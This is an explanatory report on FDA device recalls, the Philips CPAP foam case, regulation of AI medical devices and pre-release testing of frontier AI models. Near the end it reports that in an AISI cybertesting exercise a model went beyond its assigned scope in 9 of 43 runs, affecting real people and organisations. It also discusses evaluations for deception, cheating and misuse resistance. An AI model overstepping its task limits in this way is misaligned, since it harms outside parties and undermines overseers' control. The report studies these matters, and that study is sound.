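Manufacturers have a good deal of control over recalls. The FDA can recommend changes to a manufacturer's recall plan but cannot require them unless it orders the recall itself. In one case, a manufacturer wanted to change a device's instructions, but the FDA thought customers should stop using the device altogether. The company agreed to remove the device after an exchange of emails and several teleconferences.

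A manufacturer must tell the FDA about a recall within 10 working days of starting it. The FDA then classifies the recall by how serious the risk is. For class I recalls, the most serious, this took an average of 45 business days in 2020 and 32 in 2024. The manufacturer may already have written to its customers by then, but until recently the FDA often waited for the classification before warning the public. In November 2024 it began issuing early alerts for some types of device. In one of GAO's examples, the FDA issued the alert three business days after the recall began.

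GAO found that 62 per cent of the recalls were still open. Nearly two-thirds of the open recalls had started in the last two fiscal years of the period, so they had had less time to finish, but the other 880 were older.

A recall is complete when the manufacturer has corrected all the devices or taken back all those it could reasonably expect to recover. It officially stays open until the FDA agrees that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts and terminates it. Terminated class I recalls took an average of 632 business days, or about two and a half years, from start to termination. On average, 263 of those days came after the manufacturer had finished its work, so the recall itself took about 370 business days, or a year and a half. Many patients would have had a working device sooner, since the manufacturer has to deal with the last units before it can declare the recall complete.

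But these averages probably understate how long recalls take. Only 98 of the 350 class I recalls had been terminated when GAO did its analysis, and the slowest recalls are the most likely to be missing from the averages.

Late termination of a recall usually does not leave patients with faulty devices, but trade associations told GAO that it can still cause harm because patients may avoid a device that the manufacturer has already fixed. The larger problem is that until a recall is terminated, the evidence that it has worked comes mainly from the manufacturer. FDA staff are supposed to read the manufacturer's progress reports and check with some of its customers, but they told GAO that they often skip the reports and the in-person checks because they are too busy with new recalls.

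The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of its completion. GAO found that the agency missed this target in 74 per cent of cases, even with three months counted as 90 business days, or about four calendar months. GAO's earlier figure, for 2005 to 2009, was 51 per cent. The agency was about to hire three more people and a contractor for recall work when a federal hiring freeze stopped it in early 2025.

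### Philips's breathing machines

People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep. Many use a CPAP machine, which blows air through a mask to keep the airway open. From 2008, Philips put a polyurethane foam in its CPAP machines and ventilators to make them quieter. The foam could break down in heat and humidity, releasing particles and chemicals into the air that patients breathed.

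| Stage | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First known foam complaint to first known test of damaged foam | June 2010 to April 2016 | 5 years 10 months |
| First test to Philips's warning to the FDA | April 2016 to April 2021 | 5 years |
| Warning to recall | April to June 2021 | 2 months |
| Recall to the FDA's order to notify users properly | June 2021 to March 2022 | 9 months |
| Order to court-approved settlement | March 2022 to April 2024 | 2 years 1 month |

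ProPublica and the *Post-Gazette* traced the first complaint to June 2010, when Philips found foam particles in a machine a customer had returned. By the end of 2014 the company had more than 500 reports of contamination that it had not passed on to the FDA. In November 2015 another Philips subsidiary introduced special maintenance for ventilators in Japan because their foam was falling apart, but Philips left the foam in its machines elsewhere.

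An FDA inspection report (2021) lists what Philips learned next. In April 2016, a test showed that foam from returned ventilators had become brittle. A second test that August found that this kind of foam had poor resistance to heat and humidity. In early 2019, the DreamStation, a popular CPAP machine, gave off too much formaldehyde in two tests. In December 2020, the company's own assessment concluded that the damaged foam posed a significant biological risk to patients. The inspector counted at least 14 occasions between April 2016 and January 2021 when Philips learned of a possible problem and failed to respond adequately or in time. These are an inspector's observations, not a final decision by the agency.

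Philips disputes that it ignored warnings. It says that it evaluated complaints about the foam as they came in (Philips, 2023), and it told ProPublica that it recognised their potential significance only in early 2021. This explanation is plausible for the first few complaints but much weaker after the 2016 test results. By 2018 a Philips engineer was writing to the foam's supplier about a potential safety concern. Philips changed its maintenance for some ventilators that year, but according to MedTech Dive it reported the change to the FDA only after the inspection.

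The number of complaints depends on how they are counted. Philips's own review in April 2021 found about 110 complaints of damaged foam from 2014 to 2017. ProPublica counted more than 3,700 foam-related complaints over 11 years that Philips had withheld from the FDA. Citeline's *Damning FDA-483* gives a figure of 222,000. RAPS's *FDA inspection turns up more problems for Philips Respironics* explains that the FDA searched for relevant keywords in complaints going back to 2008. Many of the matches were probably about ordinary dust, but the FDA objected that Philips had not investigated them to find out.

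The FDA also received some warnings. Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips sent it 30 reports that the company identified as involving broken-down foam, none of which mentioned an injury. ProPublica found hundreds of other reports about the machines, scores of which mentioned contamination, and no sign that the FDA acted on any of them. The agency replied that the contamination could have come from outside the machines. The FDA could easily miss 30 reports in ten years among millions, though it would have been much less likely to miss thousands.

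Philips told the FDA in April 2021 that it was planning to act. On 26 April it also disclosed the problem to shareholders in a quarterly report, according to *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices*. It did not tell patients directly until it announced the recall on 14 June. By then it had launched the DreamStation 2, which used a different foam.

The recall covered about 15 million devices worldwide, and Philips expected to repair or replace them in about a year. In March 2022, nine months into the recall, the FDA decided that the company's efforts to inform users had been inadequate and ordered it to improve them. The agency thought it likely that a significant portion of users still did not know about the risk (FDA, 2024). A year later, it corrected Philips's claim to have produced 2.46 million replacement machines and repair kits, which included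 kits sent to the company's own repair centres (FDA, 2024).

Some repairs caused new problems. The replacement foam in certain ventilators could come loose and block the air inlet. Some repaired DreamStations had the wrong serial numbers and could deliver treatment with another patient's settings. CPAP machines were on the FDA's shortage list from September 2021 until July 2023. Many patients therefore had to choose between a machine that might be harming them and no treatment, and doctors warned the FDA that stopping could be the greater risk for some patients.

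In April 2024 Philips agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The decree stopped most production at three Pennsylvania factories until the company met certain conditions (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Court Enjoins Philips Respironics*). Philips also had to carry out a plan to replace or repair machines, or in some cases partly refund their owners. The court made no finding of liability. In October 2026 a Dutch court rejected shareholders' demand for an inquiry into claims that executives had responded too late (Reuters, *Philips wins Dutch court battle with shareholders over recall*, 2026). A month later Philips announced an agreement in principle to pay the US Justice Department €288 million (Darroch, *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m*, 2026).

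If Philips could have fixed every machine overnight, as an AI developer can replace a model that runs on its own computers, patients would not have had to wait for repairs after June 2021, but they would still have used machines with the old foam for the eleven years before that.

### How many people did the foam kill?

Nobody knows whether the foam killed anyone. Between April 2021 and September 2023, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports that linked health problems or malfunctions to the foam, including 561 that reported a death, but such reports do not establish the cause (FDA, *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*, 2024).

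The timing of the reports is another reason for caution. In the ten years before April 2021, there were 30 reports about the foam and no reported deaths. Between May and July 2022 there were more than 48,000 reports, over twice as many as in the previous 13 months. The foam cannot have become that much more dangerous in three months. Users were learning about the recall, some of them were suing, and Philips was reviewing its old complaints.

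With this many users, many deaths would be coincidental. If 1 million people used the machines and 1 per cent died each year from all causes, there would be 10,000 deaths a year, and relatives who had read about the recall might reasonably wonder about any of them. But if the foam did cause some deaths, many probably went unreported, because a family that had never heard of the recall would have had no reason to blame the machine. The true number could be well above or below 561.

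Studies that compare users with other patients are more informative. Philips points to research from France and Canada that found no higher risk of cancer among users of its machines. ProPublica notes that the Canadian researchers did not know how regularly patients used their machines, and that the French researchers thought a larger and longer study could be more conclusive. These results are reassuring but not final, because cancers can take many years to develop.

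Less is known about other illnesses. *There Was Something in the Air* (Valdes Bracamontes and Dubey, 2025) describes a patient whose lung disease went away after they stopped using a recalled machine. The foam is a plausible cause in this case, but a single case cannot establish how common the problem is. Laboratory tests had found that the foam could damage genetic material, while Philips says that later tests of complete machines showed the machines were unlikely to cause appreciable harm. The recall was still justified, because a company should not wait for proven deaths before replacing foam that crumbles into the air patients breathe.

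### Finding faults sooner

The FDA could do more to punish manufacturers that report late. It can seek fines, seizures and criminal charges, but it rarely does. ProPublica found that the FDA's warning letters to device companies fell from 217 in 2012 to 27 in 2022. Punishment alone may not be enough. Olympus pleaded guilty in 2018 to withholding reports about a medical scope linked to serious infections, and in 2022 the FDA warned it again about late reporting. Everhart and colleagues suggest publishing a list of the worst offenders. That could work well because three companies send more than half of the late reports, though the list would have to distinguish between companies that hide complaints and those that look for old ones.

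Even better reporting would not show how many people use a device. The usual proposal is wider use of unique device identifiers, codes that show a device's model and details such as its serial number. If hospitals and insurers recorded the code for every patient, researchers could count the people with a given device and see what happened to them. In a recall, the manufacturer could also find affected patients quickly instead of relying on suppliers to pass on its letters.

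Registries already track failures for some implants. Well before the manufacturer withdrew the ASR hip, Australia's joint registry showed that it was failing. But someone has to enter every operation in a registry, which is hard to arrange for every kind of device.

Active surveillance would use records that hospitals and insurers already keep. Researchers would identify everyone with a particular device, compare them regularly with similar patients who have a rival device, and investigate if one group did worse. They would not need a doctor or patient to suspect the device, but they would have to allow for differences between the two groups and find out what caused each event. An insurance claim, for example, may show that a patient had a second heart procedure without showing whether the first stent had failed. *Attribution of Adverse Events Following Coronary Stent Placement* describes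 work on this problem that the FDA and Medtronic jointly funded.

Progress on active surveillance has been slow. In 2016 the FDA gave $3 million to the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a non-profit whose members include device manufacturers, to start a system called NEST. It was meant to combine health records, insurance claims and registries. The FDA later spent millions of dollars more, but ProPublica found in 2023 that the promised warning system still did not exist. Critics blamed the industry's influence, while the consortium said it had never received enough money and that active surveillance could cost up to $50 million a year. That is a lot for a regulator, but far less than the $479 million or more that Philips agreed in 2023 to pay just to reimburse customers and others for its recalled machines. In July 2024 GAO reported that the FDA had begun building an active system. The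 FDA also lets some manufacturers base their MAUDE reports on registries, health records or insurance claims.

Staff cuts could slow this work. About 180 employees of the FDA's device centre lost their jobs in February 2025, though the agency later rehired some of them. Everhart told AHCJ that the cuts would probably affect surveillance most, because fees from manufacturers help pay for the staff who review new devices.

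Even a good active surveillance system might have missed the problem with the Philips foam for years. Health records can show that a patient developed a cough, but coughs are common, and the records would not mention black particles in a tube. They might not even show whether the patient used the machine. The clearest early evidence was in Philips's complaint files and laboratory reports, where an FDA inspector could have found it years before the recall.

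## How have medical devices that contain AI fared?

By late 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,240 medical devices that contain AI, most of them in the previous three years. The count comes from the American Hospital Association's (AHA) comments to the agency, as reported in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. These devices reach the market by the same routes as hip implants and are subject to the same reporting and recall rules, so their record shows how the device system handles AI. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the AHA says that more than 96 per cent of them come through 510(k) clearance.

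Most medical devices that contain AI are narrow tools that analyse medical images. One might mark a suspected bleed on a brain scan, or outline a tumour so that a doctor can measure it. A tool with one job is fairly easy to test, because its maker can collect scans with known answers and count the tool's mistakes. Frontier AI models can do many different tasks, so testing and monitoring them is likely to be harder than the record of these devices suggests.

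### Two studies of recalls

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 950 AI devices in the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent). Some had been recalled several times, so the 60 devices accounted for 182 recall events, each a pairing of one recall with one device. Of these, 79 (43 per cent) came within a year of the device's authorisation, and 108 were still unresolved.

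The 43 per cent is a share of recalls, and it would be high for any group of mostly new products, because their later recalls have not yet had time to happen. Allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4 per cent of AI devices had a recall within one year and 8.2 per cent within five. Maisel's figures for all 510(k) devices cleared from 2003 to 2009 were 1.6 per cent within one year and 8.5 per cent within six. The periods differ, but makers seem to recall AI devices sooner than other devices, and not much more often in the long run.

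Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the 182 events, and delays or loss of function for 44. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which an algorithm is unlikely to cause. Some AI devices are whole scanners or laboratory machines, and a maker may recall one for a fault unrelated to its AI.

Lee and colleagues checked the FDA's public summaries for whether each device had been clinically validated, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Among recalled devices, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for devices validated on existing data and 2.0 for devices with a prospective trial. The numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that prospective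 trials, which are more expensive, did better than validation on existing data.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found a weaker link.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
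| Timing | 43% of recall events within a year | Median of 458 days to recall |
| Risk when clinical evidence was missing | Odds ratio 2.8 | Hazard ratio 1.39 |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The interval in the right-hand column is a credible interval, which means that, under the researchers' model, the true hazard ratio has a 95 per cent probability of lying within it. The interval includes a hazard ratio of 1, which would mean no difference in risk, so the data are too weak to support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that missing information was associated with a higher chance of recall.

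Still, both intervals include a doubling of risk, so the studies are compatible. Ren and colleagues used a statistical method that pulls weak associations towards 1, which may explain part of the difference. They also compared devices that had no information about clinical studies with devices that had published studies, while Lee and colleagues counted any validation in the FDA's summaries. Both teams studied nearly all the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2024, so their samples must overlap heavily, and the second study is more a reanalysis than an independent check.

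Ren and colleagues also found weak evidence that some problems come from how people use the devices. Devices with reports of incorrect use had 3.3 times the hazard of recall, although the interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71. A maker that tests only the algorithm on a fixed set of scans would not find such problems.

### What missing validation may mean

Skipping clinical validation could cause recalls directly. An algorithm trained on scans from one hospital may misread scans from another hospital's machines, and a test on patients from other hospitals would probably reveal the problem before release.

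But a company that skips validation may also rush its software testing, write poor instructions and handle complaints badly. Its devices would then have more recalls even if the missing study would have found no problems, and requiring that study would not change the company's other habits. Lee and colleagues' adjustments cannot rule this out, because company type and specialty are weak indicators of how careful a company is. Some companies may also have run validation studies that do not appear in the FDA's summary.

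A breakdown of the recalls by cause could help separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues did not publish one. If validation itself prevents failures, validated devices should have fewer diagnostic errors than other devices but about as many physical faults. If missing validation is mainly a sign of a careless company, unvalidated devices should have more faults of every kind.

The largest effect Lee and colleagues found is also hard to interpret. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recall events and almost 99 per cent of the recalled units. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. A simpler explanation is that listed companies sell far more units, so more people can notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for sales.

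Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective evaluation or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second idea deserves attention even if the link with recalls is weak, because makers have often been late with the studies that the FDA orders after approval and can usually keep selling in the meantime. If clearances lapsed, a maker that missed the deadline would have to stop selling the device.

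### Watching for decline

An AI device can get worse without anyone changing it. The patients may grow older, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or doctors may change how they define a disease, and an algorithm trained on the old data then makes more mistakes. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians usually check for this by hand and only occasionally. They cite a review that found 9 per cent of the AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

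The figure matches one in a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, who examined the FDA's public documents for 692 AI devices. They found a prospective study for surveillance after sale in the documents for 9.0 per cent of the devices. A maker can plan to monitor a device without such a study, and can monitor it without the FDA's documents mentioning it. The share of AI devices monitored after sale is therefore probably higher than 9 per cent, but public information is not enough to check this.

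Dolin and colleagues want monitoring to work as a formal statistical test. If M₀ is the tool's performance before release, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that doctors would accept, the test should raise an alarm when there is good evidence that

M₀ − M₁ > τ

and the people running it should know how often it will raise a false one. The difficulty lies in measuring M₁, because someone has to find out what the right answers were.

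Suppose a tool found 90 per cent of tumours at launch, and a hospital wants to know if this has fallen to 85 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 250 patients with tumours. If one scan in 100 shows a tumour, it has to confirm whether a tumour was present in about 25,000 cases, including those the tool marked as clear. A large hospital group could do this, but the number is too high for a single clinic. The tool's performance can also fall steeply for one group of patients while the average changes little, and checking each group separately takes even more cases.

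### Changes agreed in advance

When an algorithm's performance declines, its maker can often repair it by retraining it on newer data. If each retraining needed a new application, the maker might leave the algorithm unrepaired. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by letting the FDA review planned changes in advance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them.

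The maker submits the plan with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make and describes how it will collect new data, retrain the algorithm, test the result and release the update. It also sets the score an update must reach in each test and assesses the risks of the changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any listed change that passes the tests, keeping a record instead of filing a new application. The plan does not permit the release of unlisted changes or updates that fail a test.

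An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. For this type of device, the FDA requires a protocol that defines how large a change to the specifications or the intended patients and uses would significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also give the measures, pass marks and methods of analysis for testing smaller changes. The developer must take larger changes back to the FDA.

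In 2019 the FDA used a hypothetical alarm system for intensive care to show which changes a plan would allow. The system reads a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds when the patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that it still catches at least as many real emergencies. If the retrained software can also predict trouble 15 minutes ahead, the maker can't advertise this under the plan, because prediction is a new claim that the FDA has not reviewed.

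These plans also limit the gradual drift that occurs in chains of predicates. A pass mark set at the start does not fall with each update, and US law lets later applicants use as a predicate only the version that the FDA reviewed, not one changed under the plan.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, likens such a plan to "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The weakness of these plans is that a maker that can run the approved test as often as it likes will eventually pass by luck. If a version that should fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the maker tries 20 such versions on fresh samples, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same sample is no safer, because the maker may end up fitting the software to it. A good plan must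 therefore limit the number of attempts as well as set the pass mark.

### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to fit into such a plan because users can type anything and the answer can differ each time. The FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a language model, a product from UpDoc that it cleared in December 2025. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol governs the medical side, and a clinician supervises.

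In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that depend more heavily on such models. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and the agency left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. The levels of independence, from lowest to highest, are giving information without a recommendation, recommending an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. A recommendation still counts as one if the software adds "talk to your doctor." In the agency's examples, as Innolitics describes them, suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital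 is high-risk, even though the software only gives advice in both cases.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes two complications. Patients may be less able than doctors to spot a wrong answer, and a chat that begins with general information can become more directive. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how the axes relate to its three device classes or how much evidence each level of risk would require, so a maker can place its product on the grid and still not know what it has to do next.

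The FDA is considering competence tests for generative devices before sale, modelled on the training of doctors. Examiners cannot test a medical student on every possible patient, so they sample knowledge and skills and then watch the student at work. A generative device would first take automated tests in up to ten areas, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses, staying within its role when users try to push it further, and giving consistent answers when a question is reworded. Missing a heart attack would count as a failure, and so would sending every patient to the emergency department.

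The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. It could test the device on past cases, run it alongside doctors without affecting care, or use actors as patients. Independent clinicians could judge its answers, and some devices would need a full prospective study. The FDA would examine the finished product rather than the general-purpose model inside it, so a model's high score on a medical exam would not be enough.

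The comparison with doctors has limits. Examiners can assume that a student who knows the correct dose of a drug will also notice when a patient's recorded weight is absurd. That assumption is unsafe with a language model. The FDA does list implausible values among the things to test, but it is difficult to write a test for every piece of common sense that examiners take for granted in a person.

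### The model inside the device

Many of these devices will run on a general-purpose model, or foundation model, from another company. If that company updates the model, the device can change without any action by its maker. The FDA asks how makers should detect such updates. Innolitics proposes rerunning the device's tests every night. This would reveal many changes within a day, but only after patients had begun to receive the new answers. A contract that keeps the model fixed until the device maker has tested the next version would prevent the problem, if the model's developer agreed to it.

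The agency also suggests voluntary master files. A foundation model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's design, training data and known failures in health care, along with commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the developer to the maker of a drug's gel capsule, who may not want to tell the drug company what the capsule is made of but can tell the FDA.

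Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that a file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective. The FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose. Medical devices are a small part of their business, so files may be most common for models whose developers seek health care customers and missing for many others.

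### Less proof in exchange for more monitoring

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker promises stronger monitoring afterwards. The maker might repeat the original tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, can bankrupt a small company, and misses failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to the companies that would save money from the change, but its point about versions is sound for software that changes often.

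The FDA has made similar offers before. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) says that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept data collected after sale in place of evidence from before it, even where its own guidance allows this. The reluctance is understandable, given how many of the studies it has ordered have run late.

Repeating automated tests is less likely to stall than a traditional study, because the maker doesn't have to recruit patients. But the tests can only find problems that their designers thought of. Clinicians can find others by reviewing real conversations, though the maker has to pay them for as long as the product is on sale. A maker that wants to save money will be tempted to repeat the tests often and review few conversations, so an agreement to accept monitoring in place of proof would have to specify both the tests and the reviews.

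### Disagreement over new rules

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, supports the two axes as a guide to evidence but not as a new classification system. It worries that a small difference in how a maker describes a product could lead to a large difference in what the FDA requires, so companies would design around the boundaries. It also wants devices tested on the specific tasks they are sold for, not on general "competency". Such tests are easier to interpret but would miss what happens when a patient asks about something else.

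Groups representing doctors and hospitals are more concerned with who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want device makers to answer for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate both. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that does a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

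Device makers and other groups disagree about whether AI devices need new rules. In January 2025 AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, argued that the FDA's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The dispute resumed that autumn, when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices of all kinds. AdvaMed, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association and the manufacturer Olympus said that the FDA's quality rules already required companies to collect feedback, investigate complaints and correct faults, and that a separate system for AI would duplicate this work. Healthcare Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold.

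The industry groups are right that the existing rules cover AI devices, and a universal monitoring requirement would be a heavy burden for software that only sharpens images, for example. Their case is weaker for software that makes or guides a diagnosis. Complaints depend on somebody noticing a fault, and when an algorithm misses a small tumour, the doctor may not notice until the patient returns a year later with a larger one. Even then, the doctor may blame the disease or the original scan.

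The AHA also pointed out that the FDA's reporting form sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and has no fields for problems specific to AI, such as invented information or a gradual loss of accuracy. Adding those fields would take little effort and would make such failures easier to find in MAUDE, but it would not help with errors that no one notices.

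## What can tests before release show about a frontier AI model?

Unlike the makers of a tumour-detection tool, developers of a frontier AI model cannot list everything people will do with it, so they concentrate on a few outcomes they badly want to avoid. They test for dangerous abilities and for resistance to misuse, meaning how hard it is to get dangerous help from the model. They also test its behaviour to see whether it deceives people, cheats or oversteps its instructions when nobody has asked it to.

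These tests need different set-ups. To measure an ability, testers usually switch off the model's safeguards, because a model's refusal to write an attack program shows little about whether it could write one. To measure resistance to misuse, they leave the safeguards on and try to get round them. To study behaviour, they give the model tasks where it could gain by cheating and watch what it does.

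### Who does the testing

The developer does most of the testing and decides what to look for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a review of the literature that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Without such a list, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer tested for a particular misuse and found nothing, or never thought of it.

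In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models before release. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news article from spring 2026, CAISI oversees a group called TRAINS, which draws on experts from several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The group looks for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to hand over models with few or no safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024.

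These agreements were voluntary, although the White House was considering an executive order to make testing mandatory. The government did not disclose which tests TRAINS would use or what it would do if a model did badly on them. By contrast, a company that applies for premarket approval of a device knows that the FDA can refuse approval.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, including tests of how well a model can attack computer networks. Private groups, such as the non-profit evaluator METR, and customers with early access do some of the remaining testing.

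### The evidence for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer and at first went only to selected partners. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for both the same day. The table covers some of the evidence in the card and the launch announcement.

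| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses | Whether anyone could use that knowledge to cause an outbreak |
| Vending-Bench | Ability to run a simulated vending business over a long period | Whether the model would do as well with real money and real customers |
| Automated alignment assessment | Deception, cooperation with misuse and similar behaviour | Behaviour in situations that the assessment does not include |
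| Trials by customers with early access | Usefulness in those customers' own work | Rare harms, slow harms and harms to other people |

In the alignment assessment, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to the earlier Opus 4.8. It expected the same of Fable 5, since the two products share a model. Both steps resemble the reasoning behind 510(k) clearance, because Anthropic compared the new model with an older one and then applied the result to a second product. The inference from Mythos to Fable is reasonable, because Fable's extra filters are unlikely to make the model more deceptive. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is reassuring only if Opus 4.8 was safe enough and the new model's greater abilities do not make the same faults more harmful.

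Two months later, AISI reported a less reassuring result. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given it access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs (about one in five) the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Both findings can be right, because a model can behave well across many situations and badly in one kind of task. But someone who had read only that the level of misaligned behaviour was low would not have expected the second result.

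Anthropic decided to sell two versions mainly because of the tests of ability. Fable's extra safeguards cover subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help a researcher or an attacker. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release, reports Anthropic's warning that the safeguards are imperfect and may get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows that the company kept this arrangement.

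That second card is dated 1 September, twelve weeks after the first. At this pace, an outside team that tests one model at a time has much less than twelve weeks for each, because the developer needs part of that time to finish the model. The team also has to read the results. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside reader's review of the June card, skims whatever had changed little since the cards for three recent models. This is sensible for a very long document, but it makes small changes that build up over several cards easy to miss.

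### Bench tests and outcome studies

A capability test is like a bench test of a device. Both measure a property of the product, such as how well a model answers virology questions or how many cycles a hip joint survives in a simulator. In a device trial, researchers put the product into patients and record what happens to them, ideally comparing them with similar patients who did not get it. Most of the evidence in a system card is like bench-test evidence. For some hazards, this may be the only kind anyone can ethically collect, but it can miss failures that appear in use, as it did with the DePuy ASR hip, which passed its simulator tests.

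The closest equivalent to a clinical trial before a model's release is an uplift study. Researchers give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, set them all the same task, such as planning a laboratory procedure, and compare the results. The comparison group shows how much the model adds to what people could have done anyway. But the outcome is only a substitute for harm, as a cholesterol level is for a heart attack, because someone who writes a better plan may never carry it out.

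An outcome study of a model would count harms and benefits among people using it for their own purposes. A developer could randomly give half of a group of volunteers the new version, leave the other half with the old one, and follow both for six months. Researchers could count delayed treatment and wrong doses among people who ask about their health, and measure loneliness and time spent with friends among people who confide in the model. Internet companies already compare versions of their products on randomly chosen users, but mostly to measure whether people click or stay.

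Such a study would miss harm to people outside it. If one user in a million uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims are the hospital's patients, who are in neither group. Researchers could instead randomise whole organisations, giving some a model that finds security flaws and comparing later break-ins with those at organisations still waiting for it. This would measure the benefit to defenders fairly well, but not what attackers would do with the same model, because researchers would not give it to a random sample of criminals.

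The other obstacle is time, because a six-month study would last longer than two of Anthropic's twelve-week intervals, and many users would have left the tested model by the time the results came out. The results would still be useful if the next version were similar to the old one in the relevant ways, but the developer would have to show that it was.

### When a poor score is not reassuring

A success in an ability test shows more about what a model can do than a failure does. If a model breaks into a well-protected practice network, the testers know it has that ability, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with their instructions, tools and budget. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a model can do depends on all of these, and on the systems that other companies build around it.

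When METR evaluated OpenAI's model o3 in 2025, it said that it had worked in a relatively short time, had used only simple software to let the model act on its own, and expected more effort to raise the scores. More testing changed OpenAI's assessment of a later model, Astra. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach a "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

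Using more computing power does not always improve a model's test results. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected its system card to say that the model had done best on Vending-Bench at the "high" effort setting, not at the maximum. A tester who used only the maximum setting would have underestimated the model. Device makers face less of this problem because a hip joint has no prompt or effort setting that changes how it performs in a simulator.

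A regulator who wants to rule out an ability therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried to find it. It would help if testers published the hours they spent, the tools and instructions they used, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. If doubling the effort raised a model's score from 20 to 35 per cent, the higher score would be a poor guide to what an attacker with six months could achieve.

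### Averages that hide unreliable behaviour

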